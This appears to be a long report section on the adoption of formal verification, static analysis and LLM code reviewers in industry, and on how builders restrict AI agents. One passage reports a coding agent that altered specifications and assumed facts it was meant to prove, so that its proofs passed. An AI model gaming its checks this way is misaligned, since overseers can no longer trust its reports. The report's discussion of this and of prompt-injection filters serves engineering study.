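Railways have used proof for decades, often for software that does the work of a person watching trains and setting signals by hand. Replacing that person takes a huge investment, and a small software error can make trains collide. In their survey of industrial uses, ter Beek and colleagues list several systems developed with the B method, which uses a theorem prover to check each step from specification to code. These are Line 14 of the Paris Metro, its derivatives in Paris and New York, and the driverless shuttle at Paris–Roissy airport. Alstom also used B to analyse a train control system that now runs on about 100 metro lines.

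Specialist firms such as ClearSy, Systerel and Prover have much of the expertise, and they supply tools that already meet the railway standard for checking safety-critical software. One of the survey's authors works for ClearSy. Prover, which sells formal verification, reports that it can halve the time spent on testing at the track and that it always finds errors, even in systems that have passed ordinary tests. Of 328 good-quality papers on formal methods in railways, only 79 involved industry, so published research is a poor guide to how much railways use formal methods.

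The European railway standard highly recommends formal methods for software at the two highest safety levels. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to use them, because a proof can help their software pass certification. One of Dodds's colleagues spoke to a high-assurance manufacturer that lacked this incentive. Its certification process required millions of manually written tests, and a proof would not have replaced them.

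### Jane Street's 25 years without proof

In June 2026 Yaron Minsky of Jane Street wrote that he had spent 25 years telling people the firm had no interest in formal methods. The firm knew about these methods and cared about correctness. It had invested a lot in testing, and it relies heavily on OxCaml, its own extension of the programming language OCaml. Minsky regards OxCaml's type system as a lightweight formal method from which the firm has benefited enormously.

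Full proof took too much effort to seem worthwhile even for Jane Street's most critical software, with hardware design as the main exception. Minsky gave seL4 as an example of that effort, which he thought could make sense for a security-critical microkernel with a fairly clear specification. The good type system may have made it easier to decide against proof by leaving fewer errors for a proof to catch, although Minsky doesn't say so.

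The table compares the cases. The manufacturer in its last row is the one that Dodds's colleague spoke to.

| Case | Cost | Who had the expertise | Methods already in place | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | About 20 person-years for the proof | A research group that built many of its own tools | Light testing and early use | Research funding |
| CompCert at MTU | The price of a compiler; its makers had spent six person-years on the proof | The compiler's makers | An older compiler | Credit towards nuclear certification |
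| TLA+ at AWS | Two to three weeks for an engineer to get useful results | Engineers who taught themselves, then taught others | Reviews, static analysis, stress tests, fault injection | Persistent bugs, then a complex new database |
| LibCrypto | About nine person-months for two algorithms | A long-standing team, mostly from Galois | Years of audits, testing and fuzzing | Code on which much of the internet's security depends |
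| Railways | Few published figures | Specialist suppliers and large manufacturers | Manual signalling, testing on site | Automation, and a standard that recommends proof |
| Jane Street before 2026 | Judged too high | Mostly absent, though many programmers had a suitable background | An advanced type system and extensive testing | Declined: not worth the cost |
| High-assurance manufacturer | Training, engineering time and delays | Outside consultants | A reliability process it trusted | Declined: no effect on sales |

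Both the companies that adopted proof and those that declined already used cheaper methods, so having good tests doesn't predict the decision alone. AWS went further because it had found serious errors that its tests kept missing. The manufacturer saw no gap in its existing methods that mattered to its customers. No single accident prompted any of these decisions, although the bugs that bothered Newcombe were real operational problems. Seven cases published for different reasons can't establish a rule, but they are evidence against the idea that companies adopt proof only after a disaster.

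### What coding agents changed

Jane Street is now building a formal methods team, and Minsky credits coding agents, which reduce the work of writing proofs. Many programmers know roughly why their code works but can't express the reason in a form that a proof assistant accepts, and a model can supply the technical knowledge to do so. When Minsky wrote, models still needed human guidance on complex proofs.

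Agents also make proofs more useful. They write code quickly, but Minsky finds it too complicated and full of strange bugs, so people have to spend a lot of time checking it. Proofs could replace some of that checking and give the agent more complete feedback than tests can while it writes. Jane Street had already seen this with types. If the type system rules out data races, in which two parts of a program access the same data at once and interfere with each other, an agent's code is almost certain to have none. In the break-even model, the cost of proof falls while the loss it could prevent rises.

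Minsky suggests that the firm could put more of the specification into OxCaml's types, or add rules on how code may change data to make some proofs easier. The firm controls its own programming language, and its programmers are eager enough for new type features to complain when they arrive late. Few companies have either advantage. Minsky's post is also a job advertisement from a team that was only starting to interview people, so it's good evidence of a change in policy but provides no evidence yet about results.

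Kleppmann had predicted this kind of change in December 2025. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs on the scale of seL4's, and expected models to automate the job within a few years. He argued that a model that invents a bad proof does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He expected the difficulty to move to writing the right specification, and then to persuading engineers that proof had become practical. Jane Street's decision six months later fits his forecast, but the firm was already devoted to advanced types, so it was a likely place for the change to come first.

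Arnaud Spiwack, a programmer with a PhD in proving programs correct, describes building a small SAT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, in *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026). He wrote the specifications and left nearly all the code and all the proofs to a coding agent. This was much faster than writing the code and proofs by hand, and the agent was good at repairing proofs after a change and at explaining why something couldn't be proved. But he thought he would have finished sooner if he had written the program himself without a proof.

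Cost was part of the problem. Spiwack usually used up a week's allowance of model time in less than two days, and he guessed that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the code. A cheaper model gave disastrous results. These figures come from one person's experiment in September 2026, and he discloses that his employer sells expertise in this area. They may soon be out of date because prices and models change quickly.

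Cheaper models wouldn't fix the problems with the specification. The solver's overall goal was easy to state, but the proof also needed an invariant of about 50 lines, describing a condition that stays true throughout the run. Spiwack left out parts of the invariant at first, and the agent spent a long time trying to prove something false. The agent also altered specifications and assumed facts it was supposed to prove. A proof checker can't detect an altered specification, because the new proof may be valid for it. Spiwack recommends keeping the few statements that matter in a separate place where a person will notice any edit.

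The older projects had the same weakness. Boston and colleagues thought that accidental errors in the LibCrypto proofs were most likely to be in the specifications, even when experts wrote them. At least one member of the verification team and one expert on the library reviewed every line.

Even so, moving the difficulty from proofs to specifications should make some software much easier to verify. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, less than 2% of the effort spent on the proof. For the first two LibCrypto algorithms, the specifications a reader has to trust totaled 603 lines, most of them taken from earlier projects with slight changes. If proofs took no human effort, projects like these would require far less work, provided that models could also find the invariants, which took up most of the effort in the larger part of the seL4 proof.

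Ordinary software is harder to verify because often nobody has written down exactly what it should do. Spiwack couldn't find a useful specification for his solver's parser or command-line interface, and no proof covered the code's efficiency, so he still had to read the code. Brooker and Desai hope that AI assistants will help developers write specifications too. That would remove more of the barrier, but the poor translations from plain language in the planning benchmark described earlier suggest that somebody will still have to check the specifications.

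Combining proofs also remains a problem even when they take less work to produce. In *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* (2026), Galois complains that the C language alone has dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions. It calls for shared foundations, and for compilers and translators that come with proofs, so that a guarantee about source code still holds for the program that runs. Galois would benefit from that work, but AWS also acknowledges the problem, warning in its own list of caveats that two tools may disagree about the same code.

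IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS product, doesn't ask its users for a specification. It works out who could gain access under a customer's existing permission rules and lists the results as findings, which the customer marks as intended or not. Ter Beek and colleagues regard this as a way of refining a formal specification, although the customer never sees any logic. By late 2022 the system behind it was producing more than a billion logical queries a day. An agent builder could use a similar tool to list what the current permission rules would let an agent do. Somebody would still have to recognise the dangerous entries, but that takes knowledge of the business rather than training in proof.

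## Field records of static analysis in large companies

Several large companies have published how often their engineers act on static analysis warnings. These figures are better evidence about adoption than a single successful project, because they cover ordinary work by thousands of engineers. However, most of them come from the teams that built the tools.

### Infer at Facebook

The analyser Infer grew out of academic research on reasoning about programs, and Facebook bought the start-up behind it in 2013. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways the company delivered Infer's warnings to its engineers.

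At first, Infer ran once a night over all the code of the Facebook Android app. The Infer team went through its warnings by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Those developers acted on almost none of them. The team believed fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, so most of the ignored ones were probably real bugs.

The team then moved Infer into code review, where a colleague reads each change before it is merged into the main code. Infer ran on every submitted change, usually within 15 minutes, and posted its warnings as comments. The fix rate rose to over 70%. If a fifth of the warnings were false and engineers ignored those, they fixed about seven of every eight real bugs it reported.

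This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on adoption. The analysis, its false positive rate and the training needed to read a warning were the same in both places, so neither better bug detection nor a difference in training can explain the jump. Facebook's engineers offered two explanations. Engineers who get a warning about unrelated code have to drop one problem and recall the details of another, whereas during review they already have the right code in mind. The nightly list could also reach the wrong person, because whoever wrote the faulty code might have changed jobs.

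Other things changed along with the timing, though. In review, Infer normally reported only problems the new change had introduced, while the nightly list included old ones. A colleague could also see the review comments and might expect a response. A cleaner test would hold back a random half of the new warnings until the next morning, then send them to the same programmers. If the fix rate for that half fell sharply, timing would be the cause.

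A list of warnings can be effective when someone is assigned to read it. Zoncolan, Facebook's security analyser, looks for paths by which an attacker's input could reach a sensitive operation. It sends the clearest warnings straight to the engineer in code review and less certain ones to a security engineer on call. The rest go into a list for security specialists. Staff acted on about 80% of the reports overall. In six months Zoncolan caught 211 severe problems during review and 122 in the main code, although it checked for only about a third of its warning categories during review.

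### Three failed attempts at Google

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes Google's attempts to get engineers to use FindBugs, which looks for error patterns in Java programs. In 2006 Google began running it every night and put the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. A small team then sorted new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the important ones. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Google also tried posting FindBugs warnings in code review, but gave up.

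Google's third attempt to use FindBugs put the warnings in code review, with roughly the timing that later worked at Facebook. Despite that timing, Google dropped the attempt in 2011 when it replaced its review tool. Engineers had lost confidence in FindBugs because of false alarms. Each engineer could also adjust the filters, so colleagues saw different warnings for the same code.

Sadowski and colleagues count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the engineer takes no positive action after seeing it, even when the analyser is right. For example, one check warned engineers that they were passing too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week somebody complained that the warning was wrong, but it was right every time, because the engineers were using placeholders that the function didn't support. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain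 that only `%s` would work.

Tricorder, the platform Google built next, uses this idea to decide which checks to keep. It allows a check in code review to produce up to 10% effective false positives. Sadowski chose that figure "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to satisfy developers and matched the limit at other companies. Reviewers can click "Please fix" on a warning, and either the code's author or a reviewer can click "Not useful", which sends a bug report to the check's owners. If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of "Please fix" clicks, the Tricorder team switches the check off until its owners improve it. In January 2018, engineers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, a ratio of about 5%. These counts leave out people who ignored a warning without clicking either button.

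When a check has no effective false positives, Google stops the program from compiling if the check finds a problem. Engineers had ignored compiler warnings, but they have to deal with an error. Google fixes every existing case before switching on such a check, so engineers don't start with a backlog. In surveys, engineers considered 74% of the problems flagged at compile time to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code that had already passed review. Tests and reviewers tend to catch the serious bugs first, so the remaining ones matter less. Part of Facebook's jump may therefore have come from showing engineers newer bugs.

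The same survival effect limits what static analysis adds to other methods. Haldar notes in *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world* that very few of the bugs it found at Google were serious, because tests, reviews and gradual releases caught so much else. The main benefit was finding errors earlier. Engineers accepted this modest benefit because the checks took very little effort to use, and they generally used them without an order from management.

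Most of Google's checks were simple. As of 2018, the company had not prioritized analysis that follows data through many functions, because it would have needed a large investment and far fewer false alarms, and there were still plenty of simple checks to write. Facebook did prioritize it, and in 2017 more than half of its fixes for null pointers, data races and security problems involved bugs that spanned several functions. Engineers at both companies used the tools every day, so the depth of the analysis doesn't seem to have determined whether they adopted them.

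### Selling Coverity

Coverity had to sell one analyser to all its customers, while Google and Facebook could adapt their tools to their own code. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes how the company turned a research tool into a product in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. To make a sale, its staff visited a company, ran the tool on millions of lines of code they had never seen, and presented the bugs within hours.

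Getting the tool to run was often the hardest part, and a laboratory test of accuracy would not have revealed the problems involved. To find the code, Coverity had to follow the customer's build system, the programs that turn source files into a finished product. Its first version relied on the common build program `make`, and Coverity lost one prospective customer that used something else. At another company, Coverity's script misread a folder name, and the build then deleted every file on the machine. Customers wouldn't let Coverity change anything in their builds, however broken. Some used compilers so old that Coverity had to buy copies on eBay.

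Users also rejected correct warnings. One programmer insisted that a loop always runs at least once, and others believed that the C standard let them write one place past the end of an array. Bessey and colleagues found that people usually labelled a warning false if they didn't understand it. Arguing with users lost sales, so the vendor's staff tried to get many people to attend the results meeting, hoping that a respected colleague would recognise the bug.

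Some Coverity customers understood the bug and didn't care. When shown a clear memory error, they replied that the program would crash and they would get a call. Dodds's clients had already accounted for their bugs in much the same way. Coverity's easiest sale was to a team that a particular bug had badly hurt the week before, provided the tool found that bug. If it missed that bug, it could lose the sale even after finding hundreds of others. Incidents can thus create demand for a tool that is shown to catch the bugs that caused them.

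Deeper analysis sometimes made Coverity's product worse. An engineer has to repeat the analyser's reasoning to believe a warning, and every extra step makes the analyser more likely to be wrong and its reasoning harder to follow. Coverity therefore preferred errors that took little analysis to find. For many years it left out checks for concurrency errors such as data races, which it could find but couldn't explain to many users. It used its most sophisticated methods to suppress false alarms, because users don't have to understand the analysis behind a warning they never see.

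Facebook had more success with concurrency. In 2016, engineers who were about to split part of the Android app into parallel tasks heard about the Infer team's work on data races and asked for help. In the year to March 2018, engineers fixed over 2,500 races that the new tool reported. The fix rate was about 50%, lower than Infer's earlier 70%, but engineers valued the warnings because such bugs are hard to find by other means. They had sought the tool because they already had the problem, so they were probably more willing to work through a difficult explanation than someone watching a sales demonstration.

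Improving an analyser could annoy its buyers. One company fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors that Coverity's tool had found, then upgraded to a new version that reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work. Coverity then tried to keep changes in its results below 5% per release, which ruled out some improvements.

### The arithmetic of trust

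Suppose an analyser prints 100 warnings and an engineer takes ten minutes to check each one, or 1,000 minutes in all. If 50% are false, the engineer finds 50 real bugs, or one every 20 minutes. If 10% are false, the engineer finds 90, or one about every 11 minutes. With t minutes per warning and a false positive rate of p, the time per real bug is t / (1 − p).

| False positive rate | Real bugs in 100 warnings | Minutes per real bug | Chance that the first three warnings are all false |
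|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 11 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 80 | 12.5 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 70 | 14 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 73% |

Engineers give up on noisy tools for reasons beyond the time they lose. Raising the false positive rate from 20% to 30% adds less than two minutes per bug, yet Coverity aimed for less than 20% on its established checks and found that more than 30% easily caused trouble. Bessey and colleagues attribute much of this to first impressions, because people dismiss a tool if roughly its first three reports are false. The last column gives the probability that the first three are all false, assuming that each warning is false independently of the others. Distrust then grows, because engineers who expect false alarms put less effort into the next complicated warning and dismiss it too.

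Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, include this damage in a formula for OpenAI's automated code reviewer. The net benefit of showing a finding is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × damage from a false alarm

In a hypothetical example, a correct finding saves 30 minutes, checking each finding takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 20. At a 50% false positive rate, the average finding loses 5 minutes (15 − 10 − 10). At a 10% rate, it saves 15 (27 − 10 − 2).

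A company can still keep a tool that raises many false alarms in use by requiring people to read its warnings. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied an analyser that scans every change at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Of 433 alarms on its advertising software, 328 (76%) were false. Developers spend about ten minutes checking each alarm, and a second person rechecks those they judge false, which comes to about 72 minutes per real bug. The five employees the researchers interviewed nonetheless described alarms as a serious part of code review. Google's 10% limit therefore applies best to tools that engineers are free to ignore.

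### Language models that sort warnings

Du and colleagues also tested whether language models could remove Tencent's false alarms. With a basic prompt, the models removed 26% to 52% of them. Another method combined a model with static analysis to check whether the program could ever reach the suspected error. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and cost at most 12 cents per alarm.

With Claude Opus 4, this method left about 20 false alarms and 92 of the 105 real bugs. On the same assumptions as before, the time per real bug falls from 72 minutes to about 14, but the method also discarded about one in eight real bugs. The researchers used recorded alarms and models that newer ones have since replaced, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models would achieve in daily work.

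*Trusting the Tool* (2026) later found the same weakness in general-purpose coding agents, which can filter out most of the false alarms from security analysers but may also suppress real vulnerabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) therefore leaves the final decision to conventional analysis. The model writes a small program that sets up the right conditions around the suspicious code, and the analysis then determines whether the error can be ruled out. When the researchers let the model decide instead, it dismissed real bugs. Their system also found a confirmed vulnerability that both model-based filtering and human reviewers had overlooked.

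### Language models that review code

Models now write code review comments. Google's AutoCommenter, described in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), checks code against the company's recommended practices. Over 4,000 engineers at the software company Atlassian have used its reviewer, Rovo Dev, according to *HalluJudge* (2026), and Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* describes the response to the tool's comments. Uber's uReview checks over 90% of the company's code changes, according to *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025). *Building uReview, Uber's Multi-Agent Code Review Engine* (Bond and Ketkar, 2026) gives newer figures. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analyses 54,713 comments by three commercial tools in 341 open-source Python projects.

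| Reviewer | Source | Comments acted on | What counts as action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCommenter | *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* | About 40% | Estimated from later versions of the code |
| Rovo Dev | Atlassian | 36–43% for readability, bugs and maintainability | A code change that resolved the comment |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Trębacz and colleagues | 52.7% | The author changed the code |
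| uReview in 2025 | Roy Choudhary and colleagues | 65% | Five new reviews of the final code didn't repeat the comment |
| uReview in 2026 | Bond and Ketkar | About 67% | The developer addressed the comment |
| Copilot, Cursor and Codex on GitHub | Cynthia and colleagues | 72.9%, 67.2% and 54.8% | Somebody marked the discussion as resolved |

These percentages can't be used to rank the tools. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem are different outcomes. On GitHub, a developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code. Developers also sometimes accept a comment without anyone marking the discussion as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues found that this had happened in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions they read.

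The older findings mostly hold for AI code reviewers. Uber's engineers ignored comments when too many were wrong or trivial, so uReview suppresses categories that developers have rated poorly, such as style. OpenAI chose to miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms. In the GitHub study, the strongest predictor of whether a comment was resolved was whether it suggested a code change that the developer could apply directly, and long comments were resolved less often. Uber also prefers to run its reviewer on the code review platform, because engineers may ignore or never use a reviewer in their own editors.

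Language models extend automatic checking to rules that are hard to program. For example, one rule in Uber's style guide is that engineers use a particular library for times and dates. Enforcing it requires recognising when an ordinary number in the code represents a time, which language models do far better than traditional tools. Uber keeps the traditional tools for simple rules, where they are reliable and take little compute.

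The bigger change may be that coding agents, rather than engineers, receive the comments. Bond and Ketkar observe that an agent will work through 100 minor comments that would frustrate a person. An inaccurate comment can still do harm, because the agent may change the code, ask for another review and then reverse the change. This would waste computing time and make the code less stable. Without people reading the comments, a company would also lose the kind of reactions that Uber used to improve its reviewer.

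Action rates become less informative once companies optimise for them. Atlassian now selects its reviewer's comments to raise the share that lead to code changes. Atlassian's developers were less likely to resolve design comments straight away, since these often need broader changes. A system tuned to raise that share could favour comments about small, easy fixes over comments about serious problems that take longer to fix.

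### Quick results without a guarantee

The analysers that spread gave engineers useful results before requiring much work. Coverity didn't require engineers to write specifications, and it had to find real bugs on the first visit to a company. Facebook's race detector didn't need engineers to mark which lock protected which data. At Google, code authors applied about 3,000 automatic fixes a day from within the review tool. By comparison, even keen early users of TLA+ at AWS needed two to three weeks to get useful results.

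In return, engineers gave up any guarantee that the analysers would catch every error they checked for. Coverity's analyser skipped code it couldn't handle, sometimes whole files. Facebook's team had planned a tool that could prove code had no data races, but dropped that goal when the Android engineers needed help sooner. They instead proved that, under certain assumptions, a theoretical version of the detector reports only real races. Users could still be affected by bugs the detector misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn of a similar danger at OpenAI, where teams could start to treat a clean review as proof of safety.

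These records suggest that agent builders are better served by safeguards that work on the first day and rarely interrupt anyone without reason. Approval controls may interrupt people needlessly too often. If an agent asks permission for 100 actions and two are harmful, 98% of the requests are false alarms. Tencent can require its own employees to check alarms carefully, but a builder has little control over how carefully its customers read permission requests.

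Missed errors may also matter more for agents. A bug finder that misses an accidental error leaves the program no worse than before, but an attacker using prompt injection can keep rewording an attack until it gets past a filter. A small gap that engineers would accept in a bug finder could therefore make a filter much less useful.

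## What engineers say in surveys and interviews

Company records show which warnings engineers fixed, but rarely why they ignored the others or why another team never installed the tool. To learn the reasons, researchers have interviewed and surveyed users of formal verification or static analysis and, more recently, AI agent developers. The two groups answered different questions, so their answers can be compared only roughly.

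### When proof seems worth the effort

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people about their work with deductive verification, each for about an hour. They excluded one interview because the participant had too little experience with the method, and analysed the other 29. Nine of the 30 participants worked in industry and 14 were students, mostly doctoral, but 27 of the interviews covered projects at a company or with an industrial partner.

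Twenty-two of the 29 said that the usefulness of proof depends on how critical the software is, and eight mentioned how many people use the code. Ten cited cost relative to benefit as a barrier, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". These answers fit the break-even account Dodds gives from his sales calls, since errors in critical or widely used code cause larger losses.

Eleven interviewees said that proof needs well-defined requirements, or has limited use without them. One thought the bottleneck was turning a person's intention into a precise statement. Brugger and colleagues found this surprising, because the better-known difficulty is completing the proof. The specification also has to be strong enough to be worth proving but weak enough to prove.

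The interviewees mostly saw proof as an addition to methods that take less effort. Thirteen had combined it with testing or static analysis, or recommended doing so. Twelve described finding bugs as a success, although testing finds bugs too. Six said it was hard to persuade people outside the field that proof is valuable, and one wanted stronger arguments that proofs are better than tests.

Seven engineers interviewed for *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) had a more practical argument. They all believed that formal methods shorten the time to market. The engineers use Dezyne, a commercial tool for embedded software, at companies including ASML, Philips and Thermo Fisher. They describe each component in a language that resembles ordinary programming languages. Dezyne then model-checks the component for faults such as deadlock, in which parts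 of a system wait for one another forever, and generates C or C++ code. One engineer recalled that before Dezyne, the team found failures only by testing and then spent a long time working out how to reproduce them.

Five of the seven said that engineers can assess the quality of complex systems without formal methods, compared with 42% of the experts in an earlier survey. That difference could easily be due to chance. If 42% of all Dezyne users held this view, about 12% of random groups of seven would include at least five people who did. Still, the answers show that engineers can find formal methods worth using without thinking them essential.

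### Expertise, tools and upkeep

Expertise came up more often than cost in the interviews about proof. Nineteen of the 29 interviewees said that verification takes a lot of expertise and that this holds back adoption. Twelve described a steep learning curve. Nine thought that proving a program correct requires a different way of thinking from writing one, which a short course in a tool may not teach. Eight hoped that AI would help write specifications and proofs. Jane Street's change of policy in 2026 suggests that coding agents have since made expertise less of a barrier, at least for a firm whose programmers already had a suitable background.

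Poor tools make proof harder to learn. Sixteen interviewees complained about slow verifiers, and one found it unbearable to wait more than 30 seconds for useful feedback. When a proof fails, the fault may lie in the program, the specification or the tool, and users often can't tell which. Another interviewee warned that engineers who hit an obstacle while trying a new way of working go back to the old one. Proof can also produce code automatically, and some engineering teams refused to accept such code into their repository because it looked horrible and no human would have written it.

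Respondents to a larger survey ranked the obstacles differently. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, collected 216 responses between 2017 and 2019 from people interested in critical systems. Of seven obstacles to using formal methods, respondents considered scaling to large systems the toughest, followed by skills and education.

The Dezyne users had partly solved the scaling problem by splitting components that were too large to check into smaller ones, which one engineer could then verify within minutes. Four of the seven said the approach scaled well, but the users still wanted researchers to give scalability a high priority, perhaps because splitting components takes time. Chiari and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that makes Dezyne, describe its learning curve as fairly flat for experienced programmers, but the users they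 interviewed found the notation difficult.

The studies disagree most about maintenance. Twelve of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed said it was hard to keep proofs up to date as code changed. Eight complained of unstable proofs, and one of them said a slight change to a definition could break apparently random proofs. The researchers concluded that proof suits "frozen" code better than code that keeps changing. In the earlier survey, however, respondents rated maintenance the least difficult of the seven obstacles.

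This is probably because the survey covered many kinds of formal method. A model checker can repeat its search automatically after a change, but an engineer may have to repair a proof by hand. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that people who had used theorem proving in practice were more likely to call maintenance tough than people who had used model checking. Maintenance therefore seems to be a serious obstacle to proof in particular.

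The survey's list of obstacles left out cost, so the ranking can't show how cost compares with the others. Several respondents added it themselves, along with poor fit with existing processes and doubts about practical benefits. Private interest was the strongest motive for using formal methods, and regulators were a minor one. Rules may still affect companies more than this suggests. The researchers recruited through professional groups and mailing lists, where people with a personal interest in the subject are easy to find. A railway supplier may also use proof to meet a standard, even if its engineers would have liked proof anyway.

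People who use static analysis have different complaints. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, all of whom thought that using the tools was beneficial. Their barriers included false positives and the way the tools presented warnings. Johnson and colleagues suggested that tools should interact with developers to help them fix defects. Similarly, at Google, a clearer message stopped complaints about a warning that had been right all along. The researchers ran the study because developers weren't using the tools much, so the unanimous approval also shows that a favourable opinion is a poor predictor of use.

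### How builders limit their agents

Teams that run agents in real work often restrict them heavily. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, basing their main results on the 86 that described agents in full or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps (single operations such as a model call or tool use) before needing a person's input, and 47% took at most four. About 7% had no explicit limit. With prototypes and research systems included, the agents tended to run longer.

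In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, the agent followed a largely fixed workflow. For example, one AI agent for insurance looked up a patient's coverage, reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary and then identified risks. It had some freedom within each task but couldn't choose different tasks. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan, and it ran that agent in a sandbox with automatic checks on the final output.

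The teams described several ways of reducing security risks:

| Safeguard | Teams | Example or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 6 | An agent writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and engineers carry it out |
| Sandbox or simulated environment | 3 | An agent tests code changes in a copy of the real system before software checks allow a merge |
| Restricted interface to production tools | 1 | The team wrote its own layer between the agent and the tools |
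| Permissions that match the user's | 1 | The team found conflicting, fine-grained permissions hard to enforce |

None of these safeguards requires a proof, and most need only ordinary engineering skills. Builders also had reasons to adopt them besides preventing harm. The interviewed teams limited their agents' steps to keep the agents reliable and to save time and money. Security ranked behind the quality and correctness of the output. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they used agents to raise productivity, and only 12% said they used them to reduce risk. A safeguard that helps an agent finish its work correctly can spread among builders who think little about safety.

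Delay and computing costs seem less likely to deter these builders. Two-thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, so a check that adds a few seconds would rarely matter. Most interviewed teams used the best model they could get, regardless of price, because the model cost little compared with the time of the nurses or engineers it helped. Voice agents are an exception, because even short delays disrupt a conversation.

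### Judging whether an agent works

In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluating deployed agents said they used human evaluation. The paper reports this as the share of agents that depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure only shows how many used it at all. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. About half also used a language model as a judge, and every interviewed team that did so kept some human review.

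The figure covers several kinds of checking. For example, medical professionals may assess a healthcare agent's answers during development, and an engineer may approve or reject an agent's proposal while it's running. Only the second kind acts as an approval control, because an expert who tests an agent before release won't be there to stop a bad action afterwards.

Many teams have no agreed set of correct answers to test against. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams worked without a formal benchmark and relied on feedback from users and experts or on comparing versions in real use. One team spent months creating about 40 test scenarios, then six more months expanding the set to about 100. Some teams have to adapt their agents so heavily to each client that a common benchmark would help little.

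Builders of coding agents have similar trouble even though they can run the code. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed 80 more for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). Eighteen of the interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. An agent could get different scores on two runs with the same model and surrounding software, so a lower score might be due to chance or a real fault. Tests written for an old solution could reject a better one. One builder said that public benchmarks became useless within about three months because developers optimised their agents for them.

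When an agent's scores vary between runs, it is hard for builders to see what a safeguard adds, because they need many runs to detect a small improvement or a small loss of performance. One interviewee said that running the full evaluation after every code change would be prohibitively expensive. Teams tried to save money by testing a representative subset or using smaller models, which may leave rare but serious failures undetected.

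A team that depends on human evaluation will get less protection from it if its agents produce more work than people can read. One builder said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another knew there was "a landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt they had to keep going. Pan and colleagues surveyed a wider range of agents several months earlier, so the two studies don't show a trend.

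Model updates also create maintenance work. Proof users have to do maintenance when their code changes, but agent builders can face similar work even when nobody on the team has touched the code, because a provider's update can alter an agent's behaviour. Interviewees said that mechanisms designed around an old model's weaknesses could become redundant or hold back a stronger one. A rule that blocks a particular command should last longer than a warning written for one model's behaviour, because the rule doesn't depend on which model issues the command.

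### Known risks and missing know-how

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build software on pre-trained models, usually ones made by other organisations. They interviewed 16 developers and used the answers to design a survey, which 86 others completed. Agent builders who pay for access to a model are in much the same position, though the study didn't look at agents directly. The table shows how many survey respondents agreed that each problem was a challenge.

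| Challenge in handling AI safety | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 86% |
| Missing benchmarks and evaluation methods | 85% |
| Too few people | 83% |
| Policies that are unclear or hard to apply | 79% |
| Too little money and time | 74% |
| Safety measures that reduce performance | 64% |

The order of the problems is more informative than the percentages, because respondents agreed with almost everything on the list. People can easily agree that a plausible problem exists even if it has never kept them from using a safeguard. Money and time ranked below knowledge, but a shortage of staff is partly a shortage of money. One interviewee from a small company said it had no big budget, and another said there was no AI safety specialist to ask.

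Some developers who complained about policy might have been willing to follow it but couldn't tell what it required. One developer's company banned untrusted third-party libraries without clearly defining "untrusted", so the team sometimes had to decide for itself. Another knew of no measure that would show whether a model was safe enough. Gao and colleagues recommend a practical checklist with specific actions for each stage of development.

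Some builders know about a danger and accept it anyway. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that everyone knew their way of working was dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". The team dealt with problems when they occurred. Explaining the risks to this team would probably change little, but it would be more likely to adopt a safeguard that didn't slow it down.

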